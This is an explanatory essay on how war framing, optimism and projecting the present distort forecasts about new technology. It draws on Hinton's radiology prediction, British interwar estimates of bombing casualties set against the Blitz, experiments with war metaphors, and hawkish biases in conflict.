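# How war framing, optimism and projecting the present distort expectations about new technology and advanced AI

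## What makes an expectation about technology biased

People make some of the same mistakes each time they try to predict what a powerful new technology will do. They may imagine it as a weapon in an all-out war, expect it to work sooner and better than it does, or assume that the rest of the world will stay as it is today while the technology changes. Psychologists, economists and historians have studied these habits, though unevenly, and their findings bear on what people now expect of advanced AI. Applying those findings requires knowing what separates a biased expectation from one that merely turned out wrong.

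In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans, an economist in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and still doesn't have enough.

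How wrong Hinton was depends on what he meant. He has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he had only image analysis in mind, and that he got the timing wrong but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The record on that narrower claim is mixed. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes software that beats radiologists on standard tests but can lose as much as 20 percentage points of performance on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training data. She also cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton made an error, at least on the broad reading, but a single forecast cannot show whether he was biased.

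### An error that leans one way

A cognitive bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction and persists even when better evidence is available. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) adopts a similar definition, in which the mind reliably produces representations that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality".

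*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people neglected better evidence. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and judged how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. Everyone read the same sketches, so that weight cancels out, and the odds in the first condition should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the odds in the second. The two conditions produced essentially the same answers. Even a sketch with no useful information drew an answer of 50% under both mixes. Participants who got no sketch used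 the mix correctly, which shows that people could use this evidence but neglected it when they also had a description. Later reviews qualify the result slightly. As Davies and Roy-Stang note, people give such background figures too little weight but do not ignore them entirely.

Nobody in that experiment had any reason to want the answer to be "engineer". *Cognitive bias*, an encyclopedia entry on behavioural economics, calls such errors "cold" because they come from how people process information. It distinguishes them from motivated errors, which serve the person who makes them. Both kinds are biases. Tversky and Kahneman found that offering people money for accuracy does not reliably remove the cold ones.

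Bias pushes errors in one direction, while random error scatters them. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare bias to a team with a bent gunsight, whose bullets all land in the same wrong place, and random error to a team of poor shots, whose bullets land all around the bull's-eye. Forecasts contain a lot of random error. When researchers asked the same software developers on two separate days how long the same task would take, the two answers differed by 71% on average.

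Distinguishing scatter in forecasts from a consistent lean in one direction requires the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with the plus or minus sign kept. As an invented example, suppose a technology arrived in 2020 and each person in two groups of five had forecast the date.

| Group A forecast | Signed error (years) | Group B forecast | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
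| 2014 | −6 | 2014 | −6 |
| 2017 | −3 | 2015 | −5 |
| 2021 | +1 | 2016 | −4 |
| 2023 | +3 | 2018 | −2 |
| 2025 | +5 | 2019 | −1 |
| **Average** | **0** | **Average** | **−3.6** |

Both groups missed by an average of 3.6 years, counting early and late errors alike. Group A's early and late errors cancel out, so its five forecasts average exactly 2020, the correct year. Everyone in Group B expected the technology too soon, and their forecasts average to a date in 2016. Only Group B's record suggests bias. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not correct Group B's average, but adding 3.6 years to every forecast would.

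Even Group B's forecasts only suggest bias. If early and late errors were equally likely and the five people had worked independently, all five would err in the same direction one time in sixteen. Forecasters also seldom work independently. They read the same papers, and one recession can delay the technology for all of them. A convincing case for bias needs evidence from many technologies and some sign that the forecasters could have known better.

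Showing that forecasts are biased requires knowing the outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone looking at the back of a target can see how widely the shots scatter but not whether they are off-centre. Similarly, we can measure how much forecasters disagree about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but we can't yet measure how far their forecasts err or in which direction. Any claim that these forecasts lean one way therefore has to rest on how people's forecasts on other questions turned out.

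### What can look like bias and is not

A description can be one-sided without containing anything false. Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for a change in judgement caused by how the same matter is described, and the effect can be large. Tversky and Kahneman report that two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in rising order and gave a median of 512. Tversky and Kahneman classify this as anchoring, because the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Since the two medians differ, at least one must be wrong, but finding the size and direction of the error requires the correct answer. It is 40,320, so both medians were far too low.

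A value judgement can't be biased in the way a prediction can, because no outcome can show that it was too high or too low. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that software would take over the reading of scans, from his prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. The prescription depends on much outside Hinton's field and on how one weighs a shortage of doctors against a surplus. Someone could have accepted Hinton's date and still wanted to keep training radiologists as a precaution, and that disagreement would not have made either of them biased.

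A vendor or lobbyist may make a promise or warning for gain without believing it, so a run of broken promises is evidence about how people sell more than about how they think. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, has said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* notes that health system leaders who argue this way cite cost savings, and Katz's employer would presumably benefit from lower costs. A radiologist who calls the job irreplaceable also has a stake, as does Jeff Chang, whose company sells software that assists radiologists and who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that full replacement never made much sense. These interests don't show that any of them is insincere or mistaken. A salesman may also come to believe his own pitch, and then he has a motivated bias.

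### Why famous failures are poor evidence

Collections of failed predictions are popular. One anonymous online archive, Boys Who Cried AI, lists Hinton's with a predicted arrival date of 2021 and a note on why it was wrong. But predictions enter such collections because they failed. If the same rule is applied to Group A in the table, keeping only the forecasts whose dates were too early, two remain, 2014 and 2017, with an average error of −4.5 years. A reader who saw only those two would conclude that the group was strongly over-optimistic, though it was not over-optimistic at all.

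Memory is selective in the same way as a curated archive. Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but so are famous and vivid things. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. For every list, they wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Similarly, people tend to remember a celebrated scientist's confident prediction that failed, but few remember the many cautious forecasts that were about right.

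Availability can distort expectations about the future as well as memories of old forecasts. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that a person who has just watched a film about killer robots may rate AI as more dangerous, and that people may underrate the risk of human extinction because no one can recall an example. These effects would bias estimates of risk in opposite directions. Both suggestions are plausible extensions of the older experiments, but they are not results from tests on AI.

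The remedy for selection is to write the questions down before anyone knows the answers, and then score all of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 participants, made up of experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 questions to resolve. The panel underestimated progress in AI. Averaged over four benchmarks, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the experts 24.6%. The panel also overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Anyone who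 saw the results for only one of these topics would have thought the panel too cautious or too hopeful about technology in general.

Scoring old forecasts also gives later forecasters a starting point. They can take an initial estimate from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and one was available for radiology in 2016. Mousa reports that in 1998, after promising trials, American regulators approved software for reading mammograms, and that by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But when researchers compared clinics, those using the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. A forecaster who started from that case would have expected problems in moving from the laboratory to the hospital, while one who started from the speed at which neural networks had overtaken older methods of image recognition would have made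 a forecast close to Hinton's. Choosing a reference class takes judgement, and it is hard for transformative AI because the definition names two past cases and there are few others to add.

### Three tendencies, unequally supported

War framing means describing or imagining a technology mainly as a weapon or prize in a contest that one side must win. At the extreme, the contest is a total war, in which whole societies mobilise and each side treats the other's civilians and industry as targets. Many people in the 1930s expected bombers to bring this kind of war. War framing is a hypothesis, not an established finding in psychology, and the case for it draws on history and on experiments about related questions, such as how readily people assume that one party's gain must be another's loss. Some technologies are weapons, so a person who expects them to matter in war may be right rather than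 biased.

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence available to the person supports. A large body of experiments has established it, though psychologists dispute how much of the effect is real error and how much comes from the way they measure it. One source is wishful thinking. Another is misjudging the odds of a series of steps. A new product succeeds only if every step works, and people overestimate the chance that they all will. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times) and the second 50%. The same mistake in a development plan produces a date that is too early, even if nobody involved is especially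 hopeful. A forecast can also be optimistic about a technology but pessimistic about its effects on people, as Hinton's was about software and radiologists.

Projecting the present means forecasting one change while holding today's tastes, institutions or rates of change fixed. Researchers have tested parts of it, including exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, but it is still a hypothesis that these parts form one general habit in thinking about technology. Radiology shows what the mistake would look like. The New Republic quotes Hinton as adding that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", which makes sense only if the number of scans stays roughly the same. But radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a figure Quiroz-Gutierrez cites from a radiology journal. Still, holding things fixed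 is often a decent way to forecast. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

These tendencies can push in opposite directions. Optimism makes people expect a technology sooner, while treating exponential growth as linear makes them expect it later. War framing makes them expect worse consequences, and optimism makes them expect better ones. Two of these errors may cancel out, so that a forecaster still gets the date right. The tendencies can also explain almost any wrong forecast after the fact, since a date that was too early can be blamed on optimism, one that was too late on projecting the present, and a prediction that was too grim on war framing. Such an explanation is useful only if the person offering it specifies, before the outcome is known, which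 tendency affects which question and in which direction.

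## What people expected of the bomber, and what happened

Between the world wars, British officials repeatedly estimated what bombers would do to their country's cities. They recorded their estimates as numbers, so historians can compare them with what happened from 1940 onwards, which makes this the best-documented case of war framing. Titmuss (1950) made that comparison from government files in *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of Britain's official history of the Second World War.

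The public heard some of the grimmest forecasts from politicians. *The Expected Attack*, the book's first chapter, quotes Stanley Baldwin's warning to the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Two years later, Winston Churchill told the House that continuous air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London. Many planners feared a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack at the start of a war, which would break civilian morale and force a surrender. *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2014) follows this fear of total war from 1908 to 1941.

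A bomber is a weapon, so it was reasonable to picture it in a war. If war framing distorted these forecasts, it did so by making people picture only one kind of war, in which the enemy attacks at once with everything it has, the victims panic and one side wins within weeks.

### How officials calculated the toll

The calculation had two parts, the weight of bombs that an enemy could drop and the number of people that each ton would kill or injure. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, considered an attack lasting 60 days that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss's second chapter. Officials were then using a rate of 50 casualties a ton, so the total corresponds to 600 tons of bombs a day:

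600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1.8 million casualties

They assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

The predicted tonnage rose over the years. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the committee, recalled that the worst German raid of the First World War had dropped only three tons on London, and he thought that an enemy could now drop 75 tons a day indefinitely. The Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's planners, put the daily maximum at 150 tons in 1934. By 1937 they expected 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours to allow for what they took to be a German love of the "Kolossal". They had calculated the 644 fairly carefully. They estimated that Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day, then subtracted a third for aircraft sent against France and more for bad weather, forced landings and British defences. In March 1939 the Air Ministry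 told the Ministry of Health that the attack might average 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

The Air Staff had much less evidence for the casualty rate. They took it from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, in which about 21 tons of bombs caused 1,088 casualties, or 52 a ton, which they rounded down to 50. Titmuss found several faults in the figure. Another official source put the tonnage at about 24.5. More than 40% of the casualties came from two raids. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to an air-raid shelter caused another 28. Using the larger tonnage and excluding those 158 casualties lowers the rate to about 38 a ton.

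Officials also used London's casualty rate instead of the whole country's. Hansard's *Air Defence*, a record of a parliamentary answer, gives the toll of air raids on Britain in the First World War as 1,413 killed and 3,407 injured, or about 16 casualties for each of the 300 or so tons dropped. Choosing London made sense because officials expected the enemy to aim at crowded cities, but it meant they based their forecast for every night of the next war on a few bad nights. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from.

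In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. At the end of that year the Home Office adopted a rate of 72 casualties a ton. About six months later it received figures covering nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which gave 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments concerned had seen the new figures or what they had made of them.

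### What the bombing did

Germany began its mass raids on London in September 1940, a year after the war started. Most of these figures come from *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter in which Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome. The hospital figures come from his chapter *Hospitals in Demand*.

| | Expected before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
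| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Air-raid casualties in hospital | Over 400,000 after four weeks | At most 7,380 on any day in September 1940 |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

Both parts of the calculation were too high. Titmuss acknowledged that his tonnage figure might be too low, since German claims implied more than twice as much for the whole country. If it was too low, each ton killed even fewer people than he thought.

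The error looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. In *The expected holocaust*, a post on his history blog Airminded, Holman calculates what the highest official estimates would have meant for a war starting in September 1939. He assumes 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day for the rest of 60 days, and 48 people killed or seriously wounded per ton. London would have had 168,000 casualties on the first day and more than two million in two months. That is about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German raids of 1940–41, and about ten times as devastating as all the bombing of the war. Holman concedes that he used the most pessimistic casualty rate and that 700 tons a day for 60 days may be too high. But the committee's figure of 600,000 dead was also ten times the real number.

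Speed explains much of the hundredfold gap. Holman's scenario needs 44,800 tons of bombs in two months. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, but over several years, and many of the bombs fell outside London.

Officials overestimated deaths but overlooked how many people would lose their homes. A ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. Bombs drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. Officials had predicted far more ruined houses than there were, although they expected each ton to damage fewer houses than it did. They studied the subject mainly to decide whether the state could compensate the owners. In Titmuss's view, visions of panic and mutilation had "obscured the plain and humdrum problems" of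 keeping families together and cities working.

This is the best evidence that war framing, and not just exaggeration, distorted the planners' expectations. If they had only overrated bombs, they would have expected too much homelessness as well as too many deaths. They overestimated the things people picture in a battle, such as deaths, and neglected the survivors who would need somewhere to sleep.

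A lack of research could also explain the mistake. A forecast from June 1940 helps to separate the two explanations. The scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data on bombs to predict the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A government book later claimed that the real raid had exactly confirmed their damage and casualty figures. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the scientists had assumed. If the match was as close as the book claimed, each bomb did about twice the harm they expected, so better data had turned the earlier overestimate of casualties into an underestimate. Even so, Bernal and Garwood did not mention homeless people.

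### Panic, hospital beds and Munich

Officials expected bombing to make civilians break down mentally, as well as kill them. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes how a government committee in 1924 worried about the crowds that had sheltered in London's Underground stations, and concluded that air attack would affect morale out of all proportion to the material damage. Jones thinks people were frightened by the earlier raids at first and then adapted. By 1938 officials were discussing using 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control an exodus from London. That year a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three or four million cases in six months.

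No such wave of patients arrived. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, a later study of the medical evidence, finds little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably. It leaves open whether distress appeared instead as stomach trouble and other physical complaints, and it notes that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital. The records can't show that people were unharmed. Titmuss wrote in his chapter *Argument of Strain* that states of mind are hard even to classify, whereas dead bodies can be counted. The expected flight, which is easier to check, did not happen either. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, reported that only 45% of the expected numbers left in the first official evacuation and that the authorities had to cajole people into going.

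The Ministry of Health had to work out how many hospital beds the casualty estimates implied, and calculations ranged from 1 million to 2.8 million. According to *Preparations*, Titmuss's chapter on the emergency medical service, the ministry's new hospital division rejected these figures as wildly impracticable. Its staff asked whether a country with that many casualties could continue a war. But they did not tell other departments about their doubts, and did not feel competent to argue with the Air Ministry. In April 1939 a Cabinet committee set a target of 300,000 beds because it thought the country could manage no more.

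From October 1940 to March 1941, at least 70,000 casualty beds stood empty while the waiting lists for ordinary patients grew. The government was paying charitable hospitals to keep beds free for air-raid victims, so these hospitals restricted admissions, and London's public hospitals, which had to take everyone, became dangerously overcrowded. Preparing for too many casualties did harm, much of it to old people and the chronically sick.

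The forecasts may also have affected foreign policy. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take Czechoslovakia's border regions. Biddle (2002), in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, quotes a 1941 note in which Churchill told the head of the Royal Air Force that the Air Staff's exaggerated picture of bombing had disheartened Britain's leaders before the war and helped lead them to abandon Czechoslovakia. This is plausible, but Churchill is not a neutral witness. He had opposed the Munich agreement, he was resisting a request for 4,000 heavy bombers when he wrote the note, and he had warned before the war of millions fleeing London. He also claimed that the government had provided 750,000 beds, two and a half times the target that Titmuss found in the files. Ministers in 1938 had other reasons to avoid war, including an unfinished rearmament programme.

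### Whether the forecasters were biased

These forecasters may have overestimated so much out of caution rather than bias. Titmuss considered it the duty of official calculators to envisage the most sombre possibilities, and a person ordering ambulances would rather have too many than too few. The experts who produced the estimates knew how speculative they were, but the departments that received them could not dispute them and sometimes came to treat possibilities as facts. If the estimates were high out of caution, the government as a whole could act on a biased belief about bombing without anyone in the chain holding one.

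A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Fear of bombing led the government to prepare shelters and evacuate people from the cities. These measures saved lives, so the low death toll was partly a result of the high forecast. Evacuation could reduce casualties because bombs hurt more people in crowded areas. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in areas with more than 40 people per acre, compared with 2.9 in areas with fewer than five.

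Precautions don't explain the whole gap. The Home Office had the later Barcelona figures before the war, and they were already close to the casualty rate that British cities went on to suffer. Barcelona also had shelters, which made it a better guide for a country building its own. Shelters could not reduce the weight of bombs dropped, and the Air Staff's estimate of that weight already allowed for British fighters. Titmuss judged the gap in casualty rates far too wide to explain on wholly technical or statistical grounds. He listed an uncritical acceptance of historical evidence and a general overestimation of German air power among the likely causes.

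The attack also came a year later than the planners had feared, which gave Britain time to prepare. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Holman doubts that a massive attack in September 1939 would have knocked Britain out of the war, but he thinks it could have been much uglier than the Blitz, because cities coped worst with their first raids. He adds that Germany did not have the forces for such an attack. The planners had overrated the German air force as well as its bombs.

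Some of the people who made the estimates stood to gain from them. The Royal Air Force became a separate service only in 1918, and Biddle argues that bold claims about bombers helped it to stay independent. She attributes this more to a tendency among airmen to see what they expected and what suited them than to cynicism. Airmen ran exercises under rules that favoured the bomber, and they largely dismissed the evidence from Spain because it did not come from a war between major powers.

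The same confidence in bombers made Britain optimistic about using its own. A 1941 review found that on any given night only about one British crew in five dropped its bombs within five miles of the target, and many in the service could barely believe it. Someone who thinks bombers are unstoppable will make grim forecasts for the people being bombed and hopeful ones for the air force doing the bombing. We therefore can't cleanly separate the effects of war framing from those of too much faith in a new machine in the interwar record.

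Some of what people had feared came true. In the summer of 1943, Allied raids on Hamburg killed roughly 40,000 people in little more than a week, about two-thirds of Britain's civilian death toll for the whole war. Two years later, a single atomic bomb killed tens of thousands in Hiroshima. Anyone who said in 1938 that aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city was right within seven years. The prediction that bombing would quickly decide a war was less accurate, since Germany fought on for almost two years after Hamburg, though Hiroshima gives it more support. Clapson (2019) writes in *The Blitz Companion* that the atomic bombing arguably shortened the war in the Pacific. Forecasters in the 1930s tended not to separate the question of how many people bombs could kill from the question of whether killing them would win a war.

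### Short wars, long wars and the telegraph

The bomber is only one case, and it is famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong. Albright (2012) quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau on the "fantastic errors" of experts who have tried to predict the next war, but such errors don't all go in the same direction. In 1914 many people made the opposite mistake, expecting a short war when the fighting would last more than four years. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks. Many soldiers and civilians elsewhere also expected a short war, although historians disagree about how common this was. Lord Kitchener, Britain's war minister, prepared for a war of at least three years.

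Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, had come closer. In an 1898 study, he reasoned from the range and rate of fire of modern rifles that soldiers attacking across open ground would die in enormous numbers. Armies would therefore dig in, and the war would become a long siege that ended in famine, bankruptcy and revolution. He was right about the trenches, though he underestimated how long industrial economies could keep fighting. Bloch imagined something very like total war because his analysis of the weapons supported that conclusion, and a grim forecast is not evidence of war framing if the forecaster has good grounds for it.

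Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, review the century since the First World War and conclude that new weapons have more often disrupted the fighting than transformed war. On that record, people who expect the next weapon to be decisive will usually be wrong. But the paper also reports that few commanders in the First World War grasped how much aircraft, tanks and submarines could change.

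People have also expected new technology to bring peace. When the first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped it would be a bond of perpetual peace between their countries. Other enthusiasts argued that nations able to communicate instantly would clear up misunderstandings before they fought over them. The cable failed within weeks, and later cables did not bring the wider peace these enthusiasts expected. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, edited a telegram about his king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and its publication helped start the Franco-Prussian War. Britain and the United States did stay at peace, as Buchanan had hoped, though it is hard to credit the telegraph with that. A general tendency to expect war would not predict the enthusiasts' mistake.

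People may instead expect the next war to resemble the last one they saw. Prussia had beaten Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and captured the French emperor about six weeks into the war of 1870, which made a short war easy to imagine in 1914. British officials based their estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs on the raids of 1917–18. They also prepared for poison gas, which had been used in the First World War. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the Air Raid Precautions Department issued in 1935–36 dealt with gas, but Germany never dropped any on Britain. In 1925 Basil Liddell Hart, a British writer on strategy, correctly identified aircraft, tanks and submarines as important but, as Regens and colleagues note, overestimated gas. All four were weapons of the First World War, in which he had served.

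Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation either. In 1914 the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was more recent than the Prussian victories, and it had already shown what trenches and machine guns could do. The bomber forecasts also went far beyond anything in the last war, because officials multiplied that war's casualties per ton of bombs by a tonnage no air force had dropped.

The two explanations differ on what people who have seen only short or limited wars should expect. If people tend to expect total war, they should still expect one when a powerful new weapon appears, but if they project the last war forward, they should expect a short war, as many Europeans did in 1914. The 1914 example supports the second explanation, but it comes from one generation, and Bloch expected a long war despite having lived through the same short ones.

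## Why conflict comes to mind first

British officials who overestimated the bomber may have been generally quick to think of war, or they may have been remembering the last one or being cautious. Psychologists and historians have studied several things that could make people quick to think of war, including the words they use, the way they judge opponents and the history they learn. These researchers mostly had other purposes, so applying their results to new technology requires some extrapolation.

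### The language of war

Nearly everyone knows roughly how a war works. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, argue that this shared knowledge helps to explain why people talk about wars on crime, drugs, poverty and even salad. War words also sound urgent and catch people's attention. On this account, people might think of war when they meet an unfamiliar machine because it is a story they already know. But the experiments on war metaphors test how the words affect readers, not why people choose them.

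In the best-known experiment, described in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The sample was 3,000 Americans, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*. The article described a war against climate change, a race against it, or "the issue" of climate change. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and said they were more willing to conserve. This held whether the article stressed the near or the distant future. Readers of the neutral version tended to fall in between, so some of the gap may come from the race version making people calmer.

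The war and neutral texts, reprinted in *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025), differ in more than their metaphors. The war text mentions the "destruction" of natural resources where the neutral one mentions their "use". Destruction is worse than use, so a reader who came away more worried may have been responding reasonably to that claim. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. They also say in their introduction that war metaphors make an issue seem more urgent, but they cite the 2017 and 2018 papers, which share three of the review's authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

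War language made no clear difference in a similar experiment in Croatia. For the master's thesis *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*, Hinić (2023) gave 310 people one of four articles about climate change. The articles used either war language or the word "problem", and set a deadline of either 10 or 100 years. The metaphor had no statistically significant effect on how urgent people found the matter, how worried or upset they felt, whether they expected Croatia to meet its target, or how far they would change their own behaviour. The average urgency rating was about 4.2 out of 5 with either wording.

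This doesn't refute the American result. Hinić describes the 2017 effect as small, and her study could easily have missed an effect of that size. With 179 people reading about a war and 131 about a problem, the true difference in urgency could be roughly a quarter of a point in either direction. Her participants also already believed firmly in climate change (4.78 out of 5 on average), which left little room for the war framing to strengthen their views. And she compared war with neutral language, while the 2017 results suggest that the difference between those two is smaller than the difference between war and a race.

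Other experiments on metaphor have had mixed results. In one that Hinić describes, Thibodeau and Boroditsky told people about rising crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a beast more often proposed tougher laws and punishment, while those who read that it was a virus more often proposed prevention and social reform. But during the pandemic, Panzeri and colleagues found that war language about COVID-19 changed neither people's opinions nor their willingness to alter their behaviour. Another team found that people proposed similar responses to the virus whether they had read about a war, a football match or a dance. Stanojević and colleagues, whose experiment with climate metaphors also found no effect, concluded that it is hard to shift attitudes with metaphors when people already have settled views. If so, war language might have more effect on opinions about a technology that few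 people have heard of, though none of these studies tested that.

Gaele and colleagues compared the responses of 126 Americans, half of them liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans, before and after they read either a war text or a neutral one. Among people who read the war text, support for climate action rose significantly only in Democrats, while fear rose significantly only in Republicans. The comparison with the neutral text is weaker evidence that the war text had an effect. After reading, fear averaged 13.6 in the war group and 12.8 in the neutral group, on a scale from 8 to 48, and this difference was not statistically significant. Support for action rose by 0.8 points in the war group and fell by 0.2 in the neutral group, on a scale from 7 to 42. This difference of about one point is borderline significant, with a standard error of about half a point.

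They had also made the war text more frightening, with extra exclamation marks and a line about keeping the enemy away, and had removed the dates from the neutral text, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that the metaphor caused it.

A more basic problem with using any of this as evidence for war framing is that a war against climate change puts all people on the same side, with the climate as the enemy, while war framing makes other people the enemy. A war against climate change might even encourage countries to cooperate. Flusberg and colleagues warned in 2018 that the effects of a war metaphor depend so closely on context that blanket statements about it are misguided, and applying a result from climate policy to weapons would be a large change of context.

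### Biases that favour hawks

People also misjudge opponents in ways that could make conflict seem more likely or more attractive than it is. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) imagined a leader advised by a hawk and a dove. They reviewed biases that psychologists had documented in experiments unrelated to conflict, and asked which adviser each bias would help. They concluded that, almost without exception, the biases make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

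| Bias | What people tend to do | How it helps the hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrate their own abilities and prospects | Each side expects to win |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain other people's behaviour by character more than circumstances | A rival's hostile act looks like proof of a hostile nature |
| Illusion of transparency | Assume that others can see their motives | Neither side thinks it needs to reassure the other |
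| Loss aversion | Feel a loss more than an equal gain | Fair concessions look like bad bargains |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to avoid a certain loss | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treat an outcome as certain when it depends on an uncertain earlier step | Planners forget that the war may not happen |
| Reactive devaluation | Think less of a proposal because an opponent made it | Peace offers look worse than they are |

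The attribution error is the bias about people that could most easily become a bias about technology. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They thought the writers of pro-Castro essays supported him, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. Similarly, a person might see a rival country's research on a dangerous but useful technology as preparation for an attack, even if the rival wanted the technology for trade or was acting out of fear. Kahneman and Renshon add that people who distrust a rival attribute its friendly acts to circumstances, so good behaviour doesn't correct their impression.

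Pseudo-certainty bears more directly on forecasts. In one experiment, people imagined a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. They had to choose in advance whether, if they got through, they would receive $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Most (74%) took the $30. But they had only a 25% chance of getting through, so the real choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the experimenters offered those odds in a single step, 58% preferred the $45. The $30 had seemed certain because people ignored the first stage.

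Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, to Egypt. Hawks argued that the land would be invaluable in a war. It would, but a war had to happen first:

P(war and defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat if there is a war)

Suppose Israel faced a 40% chance of war if it kept the land, with a 10% chance of defeat if war came. If it returned the land, the chance of war would be 10%, with a 20% chance of defeat. Returning the land would double the chance of defeat in a war but halve the overall risk of defeat, from 4% to 2%. Israel did return the land, and Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace since then strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong. That inference relies heavily on one outcome, and a risky choice can turn out well. Still, the formula shows how a casualty forecast can mislead people. The interwar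 figure of 600,000 deaths was an estimate of what would follow if the knock-out blow came, but people can easily remember the number and forget the condition.

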